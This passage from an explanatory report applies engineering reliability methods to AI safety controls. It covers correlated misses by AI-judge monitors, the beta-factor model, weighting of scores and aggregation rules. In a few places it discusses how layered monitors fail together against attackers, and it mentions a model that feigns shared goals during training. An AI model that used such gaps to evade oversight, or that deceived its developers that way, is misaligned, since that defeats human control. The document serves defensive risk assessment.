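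Drawing the tree also shows which parts the controls share. Suppose the company adds a second monitor, as good as the first, which reads the same logs. Each monitor misses 28% of attempts, and multiplying the two rates gives 7.8%. This is far too low because both monitors miss everything in the 20% of traffic without logs. They also both miss 1% of the rest, so the true figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. Better logs would reduce this much more than a third monitor, which would only bring it down to 20.1%.

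Industrial plants have the same problem. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes an oil and gas facility where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say the model should ideally include such a unit as a separate source of failure.

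### When redundant controls fail together

The 0.1% miss rate for the three redundant controls assumes that they fail independently. If all three miss the same attempts, the combined miss rate is 10%, the same as with one control. The actual rate is usually between these two figures, which differ by a factor of 100.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several controls at once for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide that reason into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several items to the root cause. Examples of coupling factors are shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. In an AI company, the root cause might be a policy document that leaves out a new type of malware. If developers used that document to train both the refusals and the classifier, the shared document is the coupling factor, and both controls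 may miss the malware.

Engineers can put known shared causes, such as the logs, into the fault tree and add a general allowance for the others. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says common-cause events in plant models cover significant dependencies that the trees do not already show. Engineers who include the logs in the tree should therefore leave them out of the allowance to avoid counting them twice.

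The usual allowance is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a control's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause takes out all the redundant controls together. With β at 0.1, the 10% miss rate of each control splits into 1% that it shares with the others and 9% of its own. The combined miss rate for three controls is then approximately

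βq + ((1 − β)q)³ = 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1.07%.

That is more than ten times the figure for independent controls, even though each control shares only a tenth of its misses with the others. Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, which does not shrink as the company adds controls.

| β | Two controls | Three controls | Four controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
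| 0.05 | 1.40% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.64% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A fourth control cuts the miss rate by a factor of ten if the controls are independent, but it barely helps if β is 0.1. In that case, the company would gain much more by halving β.

Assuming that a common cause always defeats every control can overstate the chance that they all fail. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a refinement from the Norwegian oil industry. In one version, a shared failure of two components extends to a third only half the time. In the example, this gives roughly 0.5% from shared causes plus 0.1% from coincidence, or 0.6%.

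For two controls, a correlation coefficient does the same job as β. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two controls that judge the same inputs. With ρ as the correlation between their misses, the combined miss rate is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

With both miss rates at 10% and ρ at 0.3, this is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%, compared with 1% if the controls were independent. When one control misses an attempt, the other also misses it 37% of the time. This correlation corresponds to a β of about 0.32.

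Coinciding failures have the opposite effect when controls are jointly necessary. If the protection at the three data centres always fails against the same thieves, the chance of a theft falls from 27.1% to 10%. So a committee told that two controls are correlated also needs to know whether both must work or one is enough before it can tell whether the correlation is bad news.

### Earning credit as an independent layer

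Chemical plants and fuel depots face this problem routinely, and many of them use a simple method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often a dangerous sequence starts and multiplies by the failure probability of each protective layer, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains:

frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

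If criminals send 1,000 disguised requests a year and all three controls count, one request a year is expected to succeed. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities in this way is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event, so LOPA has strict rules about which layers may count.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers lists seven core attributes of an independent protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Several apply easily to AI controls. Primatech, a consultancy, says a functional layer works as expected in actual service conditions and in every operating mode where the hazard can arise. A misuse classifier that screens the chat app but not the programming interface would not meet that standard. People can check an auditable layer periodically to confirm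 that it still works. Management of change would include retesting the classifier when the company updates the model.

A layer's dependence on the initiating event is easier to overlook than its dependence on other layers. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, cites the resulting recommendation that such sites have an automatic overfill prevention system "physically and electrically separate" from the tank gauges. If a gauge sticks, the tank may overfill, and a shutoff that relies on the same gauge will not act. A similar problem arises when an AI agent misjudges which files to delete and then asks another copy of the same model to approve the deletion, because the copy may make the same mistake.

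Under the basic rule, a dependent layer gets no credit. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* instead recommends a fault tree where dependence is too important to ignore. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that assuming independence may be too optimistic, while giving no credit is pessimistic because a partly dependent layer still removes some risk. The running example shows how much the results of these two approaches differ.

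| Treatment of the three controls | Successes per year from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| All three count as independent | 1 |
| Beta-factor model with β at 0.1 | 10.7 |
| Two count | 10 |
| Only one counts | 100 |

Counting only one of two controls is cautious, but if β is 0.1 it probably overstates the chance that both fail by a factor of ten. This strict rule still has an advantage for a committee, because a developer who wants credit for both the classifier and the refusals has to show that they are independent.

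### Where a value for beta comes from

All of this leaves β to be estimated. Engineers use checklists, failure records or expert judgment, and the checklists themselves rest on expert judgment.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe a method for estimating β that Humphreys proposed in 1987. The assessor grades eight aspects of design, operation and environment, such as separation, similarity, procedures and training, from a (worst) to e (best). Each grade carries points, and β is the total divided by 50,000. It ranges from about 0.1% when every grade is the best to about 30% when every grade is the worst. The international standard IEC 61508 instead uses a checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions, which gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and half that for the electronics that connect them. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody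 has explained the scores. Another criticism is that improving on one or a few questions doesn't change β, so the checklist gives little reason to improve.

Failure records suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the plants. Their estimates of β ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. A 2013 industry handbook gave 5% to 7% for the same groups of equipment. In the running example, increasing β from 5% to 20% raises the combined miss rate from 0.59% to 2.05%.

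The records also varied greatly between installations. Some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, and others had an unusually high share. An average from other plants is therefore a weak guide to any particular one. US nuclear regulators have a much larger set of records to draw on. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives them estimates based on a national collection of failures with data through 2020.

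### Measuring shared failures in AI controls

AI has no comparable collection. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) points out that conventional methods rely on well-understood failure modes and on probabilities from experience, while advanced AI systems can exploit weaknesses and behave in unexpected ways. But AI developers can run two controls on the same thousand attempts and count how many both miss, whereas the owner of a valve may have to wait years for failures.

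Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, worked out how controls that approve or block an AI agent's actions depend on one another. The test set had 560 actions that a control should block. One control was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict.

| Pair of controls | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
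|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formulas above give the two judges a correlation of about 0.43 and a β of about 0.46. That β is more than twice the highest value that Hauge and colleagues found for any equipment. The rules were less accurate than the second judge but much more useful when combined with the first.

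Buying the second judge from a different company did not solve the problem: when Yang tested a judge from another vendor with full records of the model version, its misses overlapped with the others' about as much as before. Other work points the same way. In a study of more than 350 language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found errors growing more similar as capability rises. If that continues, better models will make better individual controls and less independent ones. (Tests that use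 AI models as graders can share errors in the same way.)

Similar training may be part of the explanation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. People with similar training also make correlated errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1980s experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few types of fault accounted for most of the shared failures.

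Controls can also fail together without sharing anything, because some attempts are hard for all of them to catch. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from difficult cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. A committee doesn't need to settle this to calculate the risk, because the joint miss rate includes both difficult cases and shared blind spots, but it does matter when choosing a remedy. Separate training data would help with shared blind spots but not with an action that looks harmless to any reader.

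A committee should be cautious about the good result for the rules, for several reasons. The developers had tuned the rules on some of the test actions. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which they did not target, so even if their misses were fully independent of a judge's, about half of what the judge missed would still get through. On risky code from another research team, the pairs of rules and judge were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Yang concludes that the tests detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than establishing independence.

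In the same study, adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that three judges together had missed, so the rule layer's better score brought no extra protection. Another judge often sent actions to a person for review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. A referral is useful only if somebody answers it in time, so those actions need both the judge and a human reviewer. A deployment without a reviewer should use the higher figure.

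Nobody has comparable joint measurements for training methods, so Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, relied on argument to assess which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making models behave safely. Five of the conditions could each defeat training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail, for example, if a model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

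A more promising pair in their analysis is debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only failure condition these two share is that the model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. The authors call the analysis exploratory. It identifies where techniques might fail together but not how often, and two techniques with the same weakness need not fail on the same occasion. Its practical advice, which agrees with Yang's measurements, is that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails alongside them.

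A committee can begin, as process engineers do, by listing what the controls share. For a hosted model the list might look like this.

| Shared by several controls | How they could fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Wording that misleads the model also misleads a classifier built from it | Add a check that works differently, such as fixed rules |
| Training data | Neither the refusals nor the classifier has seen a new kind of request | Have separate teams collect the examples |
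| Written policy | Every control applies the same faulty definition | Ask outside experts to look for gaps |
| Logs | Every monitor is blind to the same traffic | Keep a second record by another route |
| Staff | One administrator, or a thief with that person's password, can switch off several controls | Divide the permissions |

Separation has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. A company with three different kinds of monitor has to keep three sets of people competent to run them.

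The meaning of the miss rate is the hardest thing to carry over from engineering because an attacker, unlike salt water acting on valves, looks for requests that all the controls miss. If each new attempt had a 1.07% chance of success, a criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% at the 0.1% rate expected if the controls failed independently. A criminal who finds a request that works can reuse it or pass it on, and the miss rate for that request stays close to 100% until the company fixes the weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that, wherever their tests could detect a difference, attackers got past an assembled set of safeguards more often than separate measurements of its parts had implied. Yang did not test an adversary who adapts, and warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from one.

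Joint miss rates from ordinary test sets are therefore best treated as optimistic when the harm pathway involves a determined attacker, but they are still worth having. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls for such measures of dependence in robotics, where the guardrail and the robot's controller may rely on similar models. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a Safeguards Report before deployment. The report covers how the company verifies that its safeguards work, so a table of what each pair of controls missed together would fit there.

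### Adding up the pathways

Each fault tree covers one pathway, and a deployment opens many. Total risk, measured as expected harm per year, is the sum over all of them:

total risk = Σ (attempts per year × share that gets past all the controls × harm per success).

AIChE's *LOPA* describes the method as checking one cause-consequence pair at a time against the company's criteria for tolerable risk. This is manageable, but twenty pathways that each fall just under a limit add up to almost twenty times that limit, so someone also has to total the risk across pathways.

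Under given assumptions, the sum also settles the question that the scores of Systems A and B left open. In this example, each score is the share of attempts that the control stops. The control that scores 0.2 in System A is weight protection, the only control against theft. Any one of the other four is enough to stop a misuse attempt. Each system faces 1,000 misuse attempts a year. A successful misuse attempt does one unit of harm, and a successful theft does 100.

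| Assumptions | System A: misuse + theft | System B: misuse + theft |
|---|---|---|
| One theft attempt every ten years, controls independent | 0.1 + 8 = 8.1 | 8.1 + 3 = 11.1 |
| One theft attempt every five years, controls independent | 0.1 + 16 = 16.1 | 8.1 + 6 = 14.1 |
| One theft attempt every five years, β of 0.1 among the misuse controls | 10.1 + 16 = 26.1 | 35.3 + 6 = 41.3 |

System A is safer on the first and third lines and System B on the second, although the ten control scores are the same throughout. In the first two lines, theft accounts for almost all of System A's risk, so improving refusals would do little to reduce its total risk. Once the misuse controls share a tenth of their failures, System A's misuse risk is about a hundred times as high, and reducing what those controls have in common becomes worthwhile too.

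Adding the average harm from each pathway gives the right overall average, even if one failure opens several pathways at once, provided that each pathway's figure is right. But the total doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. If a thief with an administrator's password can both switch off the classifier and copy the weights, misuse and theft will tend to happen in the same year. Two systems with equal totals can therefore differ greatly in their worst year, and for severe harms a committee may care more about that year than about the average.

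## Setting the weights

Adding up expected harm across pathways requires attack rates and harm estimates that a committee often doesn't have. Many assessors instead take a weighted average of the scores, choosing the weights by asking which controls matter most. But the weights in an average determine only how much one score must rise to offset a drop in another.

### Weights as exchange rates

With scores x₁ to xₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the average is

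y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If the first control's score falls by 0.1, y falls by 0.1 × w₁, and raising the second control's score by 0.1 × w₁/w₂ restores it. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate between the two scores. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) proves that in a weighted average this rate is the same whatever the scores are.

With equal weights, a point gained on one control makes up for a point lost on any other. System A scores 0.9 on four controls and 0.2 on its weakest, protection against theft. A system that scored 0.725 on those four and 0.9 on theft protection would have the same average, 0.76, because losing 0.175 on each of four controls cancels a gain of 0.7 on the fifth.

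Suppose the committee doubles the weight on theft protection to 0.4 and gives the other four controls 0.15 each. Offsetting the shortfall in theft protection now takes about 0.47 more on each of the other four scores, and System A's average drops to 0.62, below System B's 0.70. Because scores cannot exceed 1, a weight this large also creates an unstated minimum score for theft protection. With a pass mark of 0.75, a system that scores less than 0.375 on theft protection fails even if its other four scores are perfect.

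Most people who set weights mean them to reflect importance. Munda and Nardo quote OECD advice from 2003 to give greater weight to components "considered to be more significant". They object that a component's importance doesn't change with its units, but its weight in an average must, because the weight is an exchange rate. In their example, €100 million of national income makes up for the loss of one percentage point of protected species in a sustainability index, so the weight on species is 100 million times the weight on income. If the index uses income per head, the same trade-off might be €100 per person, and the ratio falls to 100, although species are no less important. The OECD handbook of 2008 accepts that weights in an average are trade-offs.

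Putting the indicators on a common scale doesn't remove the problem. Suppose misuse classifiers block between 85% and 95% of harmful answers, while account monitors catch between 20% and 90% of offenders. After min-max normalisation, a tenth of the scale is one percentage point for the classifier and seven for the monitor. Equal weights would then treat one point of blocking as worth seven points of monitoring, which people who choose equal weights probably don't intend.

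Munda and Nardo recommend asking the committee about trade-offs directly. An assessor shows the committee two systems that differ on only two controls and adjusts one score until the committee has no preference between them. If 0.1 more theft protection exactly makes up for 0.2 less refusal training, theft protection needs twice the weight. Four such judgments, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1, determine all five weights. If theft protection needs twice the weight of each other control, it gets a third and the others get a sixth each. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than rating importance, and it requires scores without uncertainty. A committee that wants its weights to mean importance has to replace averaging with a non-compensatory rule, under which strengths can't make up for weaknesses.

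An exchange rate between two scores, however carefully chosen, has to hold at every level of the other scores. The OECD handbook calls this condition preference independence and describes it as very strong. Its example is acid pollution, where several substances together do much more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

Redundant controls violate the condition badly. The earlier calculation assumed independent controls, 1,000 misuse attempts a year and one theft attempt every ten years. In System A, reducing refusal training by 0.1 adds 0.1 units of harm a year, because three other controls still stop nearly everything. In System B, the same reduction adds 2.7 units. Reducing theft protection by 0.1 adds one unit in either system. Theft protection is worth ten times as much as refusal training in System A and about a third as much in System B, so no single pair of weights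 is correct for both systems.

### The dean's index

Weights can also fail to control how much each indicator influences the results. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure that influence with a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio:

Sᵢ = Var[E(y | xᵢ)] / Var(y).

The effective importance of indicator i is Sᵢ, the variance of E(y | xᵢ) divided by the variance of all the overall scores. E(y | xᵢ) is the average overall score among systems with the same score on the indicator. Sᵢ is 0 if these averages are all the same and 1 if the indicator completely determines the overall score. It is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if every system had the same score on that indicator. When the overall score rises in a straight line with the indicator, Sᵢ is the square of their correlation.

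Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally in judging staff, and so gives each a weight of one third. If the three scores are unrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1 each, publications have an effective importance of 0.778, and teaching and administration 0.016 each.

The dean can cure this by standardising the scores, which means rescaling them to have equal variances. But suppose that teaching and administration scores also have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. The effective importances become:

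- Publications: 1 / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.227.
- Teaching and administration: (1 + 0.7)² / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.657 each.

People who score well on teaching tend to score well on administration too, so the weight on each indicator also increases the other's influence on the index. The three figures add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration account for much of the same variation. Teaching counts almost three times as much as publications even though the index weights them equally, and a researcher could fairly complain about that.

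Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in most of the six published indices they examined. The last column of the table below gives each index's largest gap between an indicator's stated and effective importance, both measured relative to the indicator with the highest weight.

| Index | Stated weights | Effective importance | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Health, education and income equal | 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 | 0.07 |
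| Index of African Governance | Five areas equal | Rule of law 0.76, others 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Articles in *Nature* and *Science* count twice as much as performance per head | 0.88 and 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions count four times as much as recruiters' | 0.81 and 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income counts three times as much as school enrolment | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.63 |
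| Sustainable Society Index | Use of resources and "sustainable world" equal | 0.64 and 0.06 | 0.91 |

All four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index were strongly correlated, so they ranked countries in roughly the same order and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some areas were negatively correlated. Countries that did well in one tended to do badly in another, so the scores partly offset each other in the total.

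Changing the weights sometimes gives the indicators their intended importance. In the dean's case, weights of 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 would make the three indicators equally important. But no positive weights would make teaching four times as important as administration. Even with a weight of zero, administration would be about half as important as teaching, because the two scores rise and fall together.

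For linear relationships, Paruolo and colleagues give the general solution:

w = Σ⁻¹g / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹g).

Here Σ is the indicators' covariance matrix, and **1** is a column of ones. The column g holds each indicator's target, which is its relative standard deviation times the square root of its intended relative importance. Only one set of weights solves the problem, so if any of those weights is negative, no set of positive weights can meet the targets. This happened in four of the five indices they tested. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, could reach its targets, but it would need a weight of 0.41 on "sustainable world" and 0.16 on use of resources to make the two equally important. They left out the 2010 Human Development Index, which multiplies its components and was already close to its target.

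Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, offer a method that makes each indicator's contribution match its intended weight, and suggest using it to build investment funds. For standardised indicators, the method amounts to the same formula, so it can produce the same negative weights. An investor may be able to accept a negative weight, but a negative weight on a safety control would lower a system's score whenever the control improved, which no committee could defend. Paruolo and colleagues suggest less drastic remedies, such as publishing the effective importances for users, or not combining areas whose scores are strongly negatively correlated.

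### Weights that nobody chose

The same effects occur in lists of safety controls, often because of how the list was drawn up. Suppose System A's developer adds a second misuse classifier, which also scores 0.9 but catches nothing that the first one misses. With six equal weights, classifiers make up a third of the total weight, and the weight on theft protection drops from 0.20 to 0.17. System A's average rises from 0.76 to 0.78, although the system is no harder to attack. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, because two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ that measure the same thing give it a combined weight of w₁ + w₂.

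Correlated scores are a common warning sign of double counting, but the handbook cautions against relying on them alone. In one index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may describe different steps in adopting the technology. Correlation is even weaker evidence for safety controls, because developers with large safety budgets may score well on both refusals and theft protection, which stop different harms. Testing two classifiers together, as in Yang's test of rules and AI judges, is a better way to tell whether they duplicate each other.

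The number of items under each heading can also act as a hidden weight. Suppose a checklist has four items on refusals, two each on the classifier and monitoring, and one each on incident response and theft protection. If all ten items count equally, refusals get 40% of the total and theft protection 10%. System A would average 0.83 if every item had the same score as its control. SaferAI avoided this in its ratings of safety frameworks by fixing each of its four areas at a quarter of the total. The drawback is that, with equal weights inside each area, a criterion in a short list counts for more than one in a long list.

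If every system scores the same on a control, that control doesn't affect their ranking, however large its weight. For example, if all the systems score 0.9 on incident response, a weight of 0.2 adds 0.18 to every average and leaves the order unchanged. But that 0.18 still counts towards a pass mark, which release decisions usually depend on.

Effective importance therefore provides little information about a single deployment, because it describes how scores vary within a population of systems, and one system has no variation. It is hardly more informative for two systems. If A and B are the whole population, the score on any one control identifies the system, so all five controls have an effective importance of 1 whatever their weights.

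Effective importance also changes when the population does. If every developer raised its theft protection to 0.9, the effective importance of that control would fall to zero, even though a thief would cause as much harm as before. A regulator ranking dozens of developers or a company comparing many versions of its models should calculate effective importance. A committee judging a single system learns more from the exchange rates.

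### Five ways of choosing weights

*Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides by Kovacic, warns that no weighting scheme suits every index. The methods below all appear in the OECD handbook. The last column is about a developer who wants to raise the score without making the system safer.

| Method | Where the weights come from | What it assumes | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
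| Equal weights | Every item gets the same | A point is worth the same on every control | Split a strong control into several items |
| Budget allocation | Experts divide 100 points among the controls | Experts' sense of importance is a sound exchange rate | Influence who is on the panel |
| Pairwise comparison | Experts compare the controls two at a time | Statements such as "three times as important" are sound exchange rates | Influence who is on the panel |
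| Principal components | Correlations between the scores | Indicators that vary together deserve the weight | Influence which systems are in the data |
| Benefit of the doubt | The assessed system's own scores | A high score reveals a legitimate priority | Neglect a control, which then loses its weight |

The choice of method can change the ranking. The handbook applied versions of all five methods to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland came first every time, but Korea came second with pairwise comparison, fourth with budget allocation, fifth with equal weights or factor analysis (a relative of principal components), and sixth with benefit of the doubt. Pairwise comparison gave a quarter of the weight to university education and a fifth to technology exports, and Korea did well in at least one of these.

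Equal weights are the most common choice and are easy to explain. The handbook points out that they may hide a lack of evidence for the weights, and that choosing them is still a judgment about what each indicator is worth.

Budget allocation is quick and transparent, but it works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because experts find it too hard to divide points among more. Experts may also confuse importance with urgency. After a widely reported theft, they may give extra points to theft protection because it needs work. That is a good reason to improve the control, but it doesn't show how far refusal training would make up for weak theft protection.

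In pairwise comparison, experts say which of two controls is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four comparisons are enough to weight five controls, but experts usually make all ten because the extra answers can expose contradictions. Suppose an expert rates theft protection three times as important as each of the other four controls and considers those four equal. Theft protection then gets a weight of 3/7 and the others get 1/7 each, so System A scores 0.60. The expert has also agreed, perhaps without noticing, that a 0.3 increase in refusal training makes up for a 0.1 decrease in theft protection.

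Principal components analysis finds combinations of indicators that capture as much of the variation between systems as possible. According to the handbook, the resulting weights correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure their importance. The method needs a reasonable number of systems. It also gives less weight to indicators that don't correlate with the others, which is a serious defect for safety controls. If scores for theft protection were unrelated to the rest, that control would probably get little weight, even though it may be the only one on its pathway.

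The benefit-of-the-doubt method gives each unit the weights that make it look best, then compares its score with the best score any unit gets with those weights. System A would put all its weight on the four controls that score 0.9. System B would put all its weight on theft protection, where it scores 0.7 and System A scores 0.2. Both would get the maximum score of 1. Requiring a weight of at least 0.1 on every control would not change this result. The method is reasonable for comparing countries, since governments may have different priorities and can't complain that the weights were unfair to them. It is harder to defend for developers, because a developer's neglect of theft protection doesn't show that theft is harmless.

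For a release decision, expert judgment is probably the best of these sources, provided the panel is independent of the developer and sets the weights before it sees the scores. The questions put to the panel should be about trade-offs. In conjoint analysis, another method in the handbook, people choose between complete profiles, and the analyst infers from their choices how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another. This normally needs a large sample, but even a small committee can rank a few invented systems and check whether its weights produce the same order.

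### The adjustable weights of CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a formula for scoring the vulnerabilities of AI systems, based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means high risk:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R.

U combines the likelihood and impact of a type of failure. The other five terms describe the deployment: the sensitivity of its setting (C), the level of oversight that regulators expect (G), its technical exposure (T), its reach (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). Scores of 0.70 to 0.84 are "High" and scores of 0.50 to 0.69 are "Moderate".

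Muhammad and colleagues use the formula to rank 29 types of failure in a general-purpose chat assistant. Since the deployment is the same throughout, so are C, G, T, E and R, and the formula reduces to

score = 0.35U + 0.4375.

Five terms with 65% of the nominal weight therefore don't affect the ranking, but they do affect the tiers. The constant they add is enough by itself for a rating of "Low", the second-lowest of five tiers, so even two types of failure with a likelihood score of zero can't be rated "Minimal".

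The effect of a change in likelihood or impact, relative to the other terms, also varies even though the weight is fixed at 0.35, because U rises steeply at first and then flattens. Over the first fifth of the range of likelihood times impact, U goes from 0 to 0.45, and over the last fifth only from 0.91 to 0.95. A step near the top therefore adds about a tenth as much as the same step at the bottom, although Muhammad and colleagues describe the curve as amplifying the most serious combinations.

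Their default values for six kinds of system, from an internal research model to facial recognition in public places, also involve double counting. G is always 0.05 higher than C, and T always equals R. In effect, C and G are one indicator with a weight of 0.30, and T and R are another with a weight of 0.25. Moving weight from C to G would not change the ranking of systems scored with these defaults.

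Organisations may use the default weights or set their own to suit their internal governance, regulation or policy. This is sensible in principle, because a hospital and a games company face different harms, but it also lets a developer change the verdict. With the default weights, prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, scores 0.756 and is one of 14 types of failure rated "High". Swapping the weights on U and T, so that technical exposure gets 0.35 and likelihood and impact get 0.10, lowers its score to 0.678. The order of the 29 types stays the same, but all of them are now "Moderate", from discriminatory outcomes at 0.683 down to two types at 0.588 that had been "Low".

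Someone could defend the swap as a stronger focus on technical security, and a reader who saw only the new scores would have no reason to object. An organisation that departs from the defaults should therefore record its reasons before anyone calculates a score, and publish the default result next to its own.

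## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

After fixing its weights, a committee still has to choose the formula that uses them. In a weighted average, the gain in one control needed to offset a one-point drop in another stays the same, however weak the second control becomes. Other formulas penalize weak controls more heavily, and some of them rank System B above System A with the same equal weights.

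### Between the average and the minimum

With scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted average w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is also called the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ.

The weakest-link rule keeps only the lowest score:

min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

All three are cases of the power mean, which Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, use to compare degrees of compensability:

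M = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r).

The designer picks the order r. An order of 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, an order of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as r falls without limit the result approaches the minimum. Lowering r never raises a system's score, and it leaves a perfectly balanced system where it was. (Orders above 1 push the result towards the highest score, which is the cautious direction when a high number means danger.)

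The table applies these formulas to Systems A and B with equal weights, along with a penalised mean that the next part explains. The last column shows how low one control can score and still let the system pass if the other four are perfect and the pass mark is 0.75.

| Rule | System A | System B | Lowest score that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
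| Penalised mean | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

System A drops below System B at an order of about 0.3. Few committees would have a reason to prefer an order of 0.2 to one of 0.4, but that choice decides which system scores higher. The last column probably matters more for a release decision. A pass mark on a geometric mean implies an unstated minimum score for any single control, here 0.24, and someone should check whether the committee would accept a control that weak.

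The geometric mean changes the exchange rate as scores change. One point on control i makes up for

(wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ)

points on control j, for small changes. In System A, a point of theft protection is therefore worth 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 points of refusal training. In System B the two are worth the same.

*Step 6 Aggregation methods*, a set of European Commission training slides by Caperna, compares the arithmetic and geometric means in two examples. In the first, a food that scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste beats one that scores 5 on both under the arithmetic mean (5.5 to 5), but loses under the geometric mean (3.2 to 5). In the second, a country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, but the geometric mean rises by about 4% for water and about 20% for sanitation.

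Mazziotta and Pareto suggest publishing the range from the minimum to the arithmetic mean instead of a single number. System A would get 0.20 to 0.76 and System B exactly 0.70. B's score lies inside A's range, so their ranking depends on how much compensation the rule allows. Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. In Mazziotta and Pareto's data on well-being in Italy, Calabria's lowest score (81.7) was just above Sicily's average (81.6), so Calabria ranked higher however much compensation the rule allowed.

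### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

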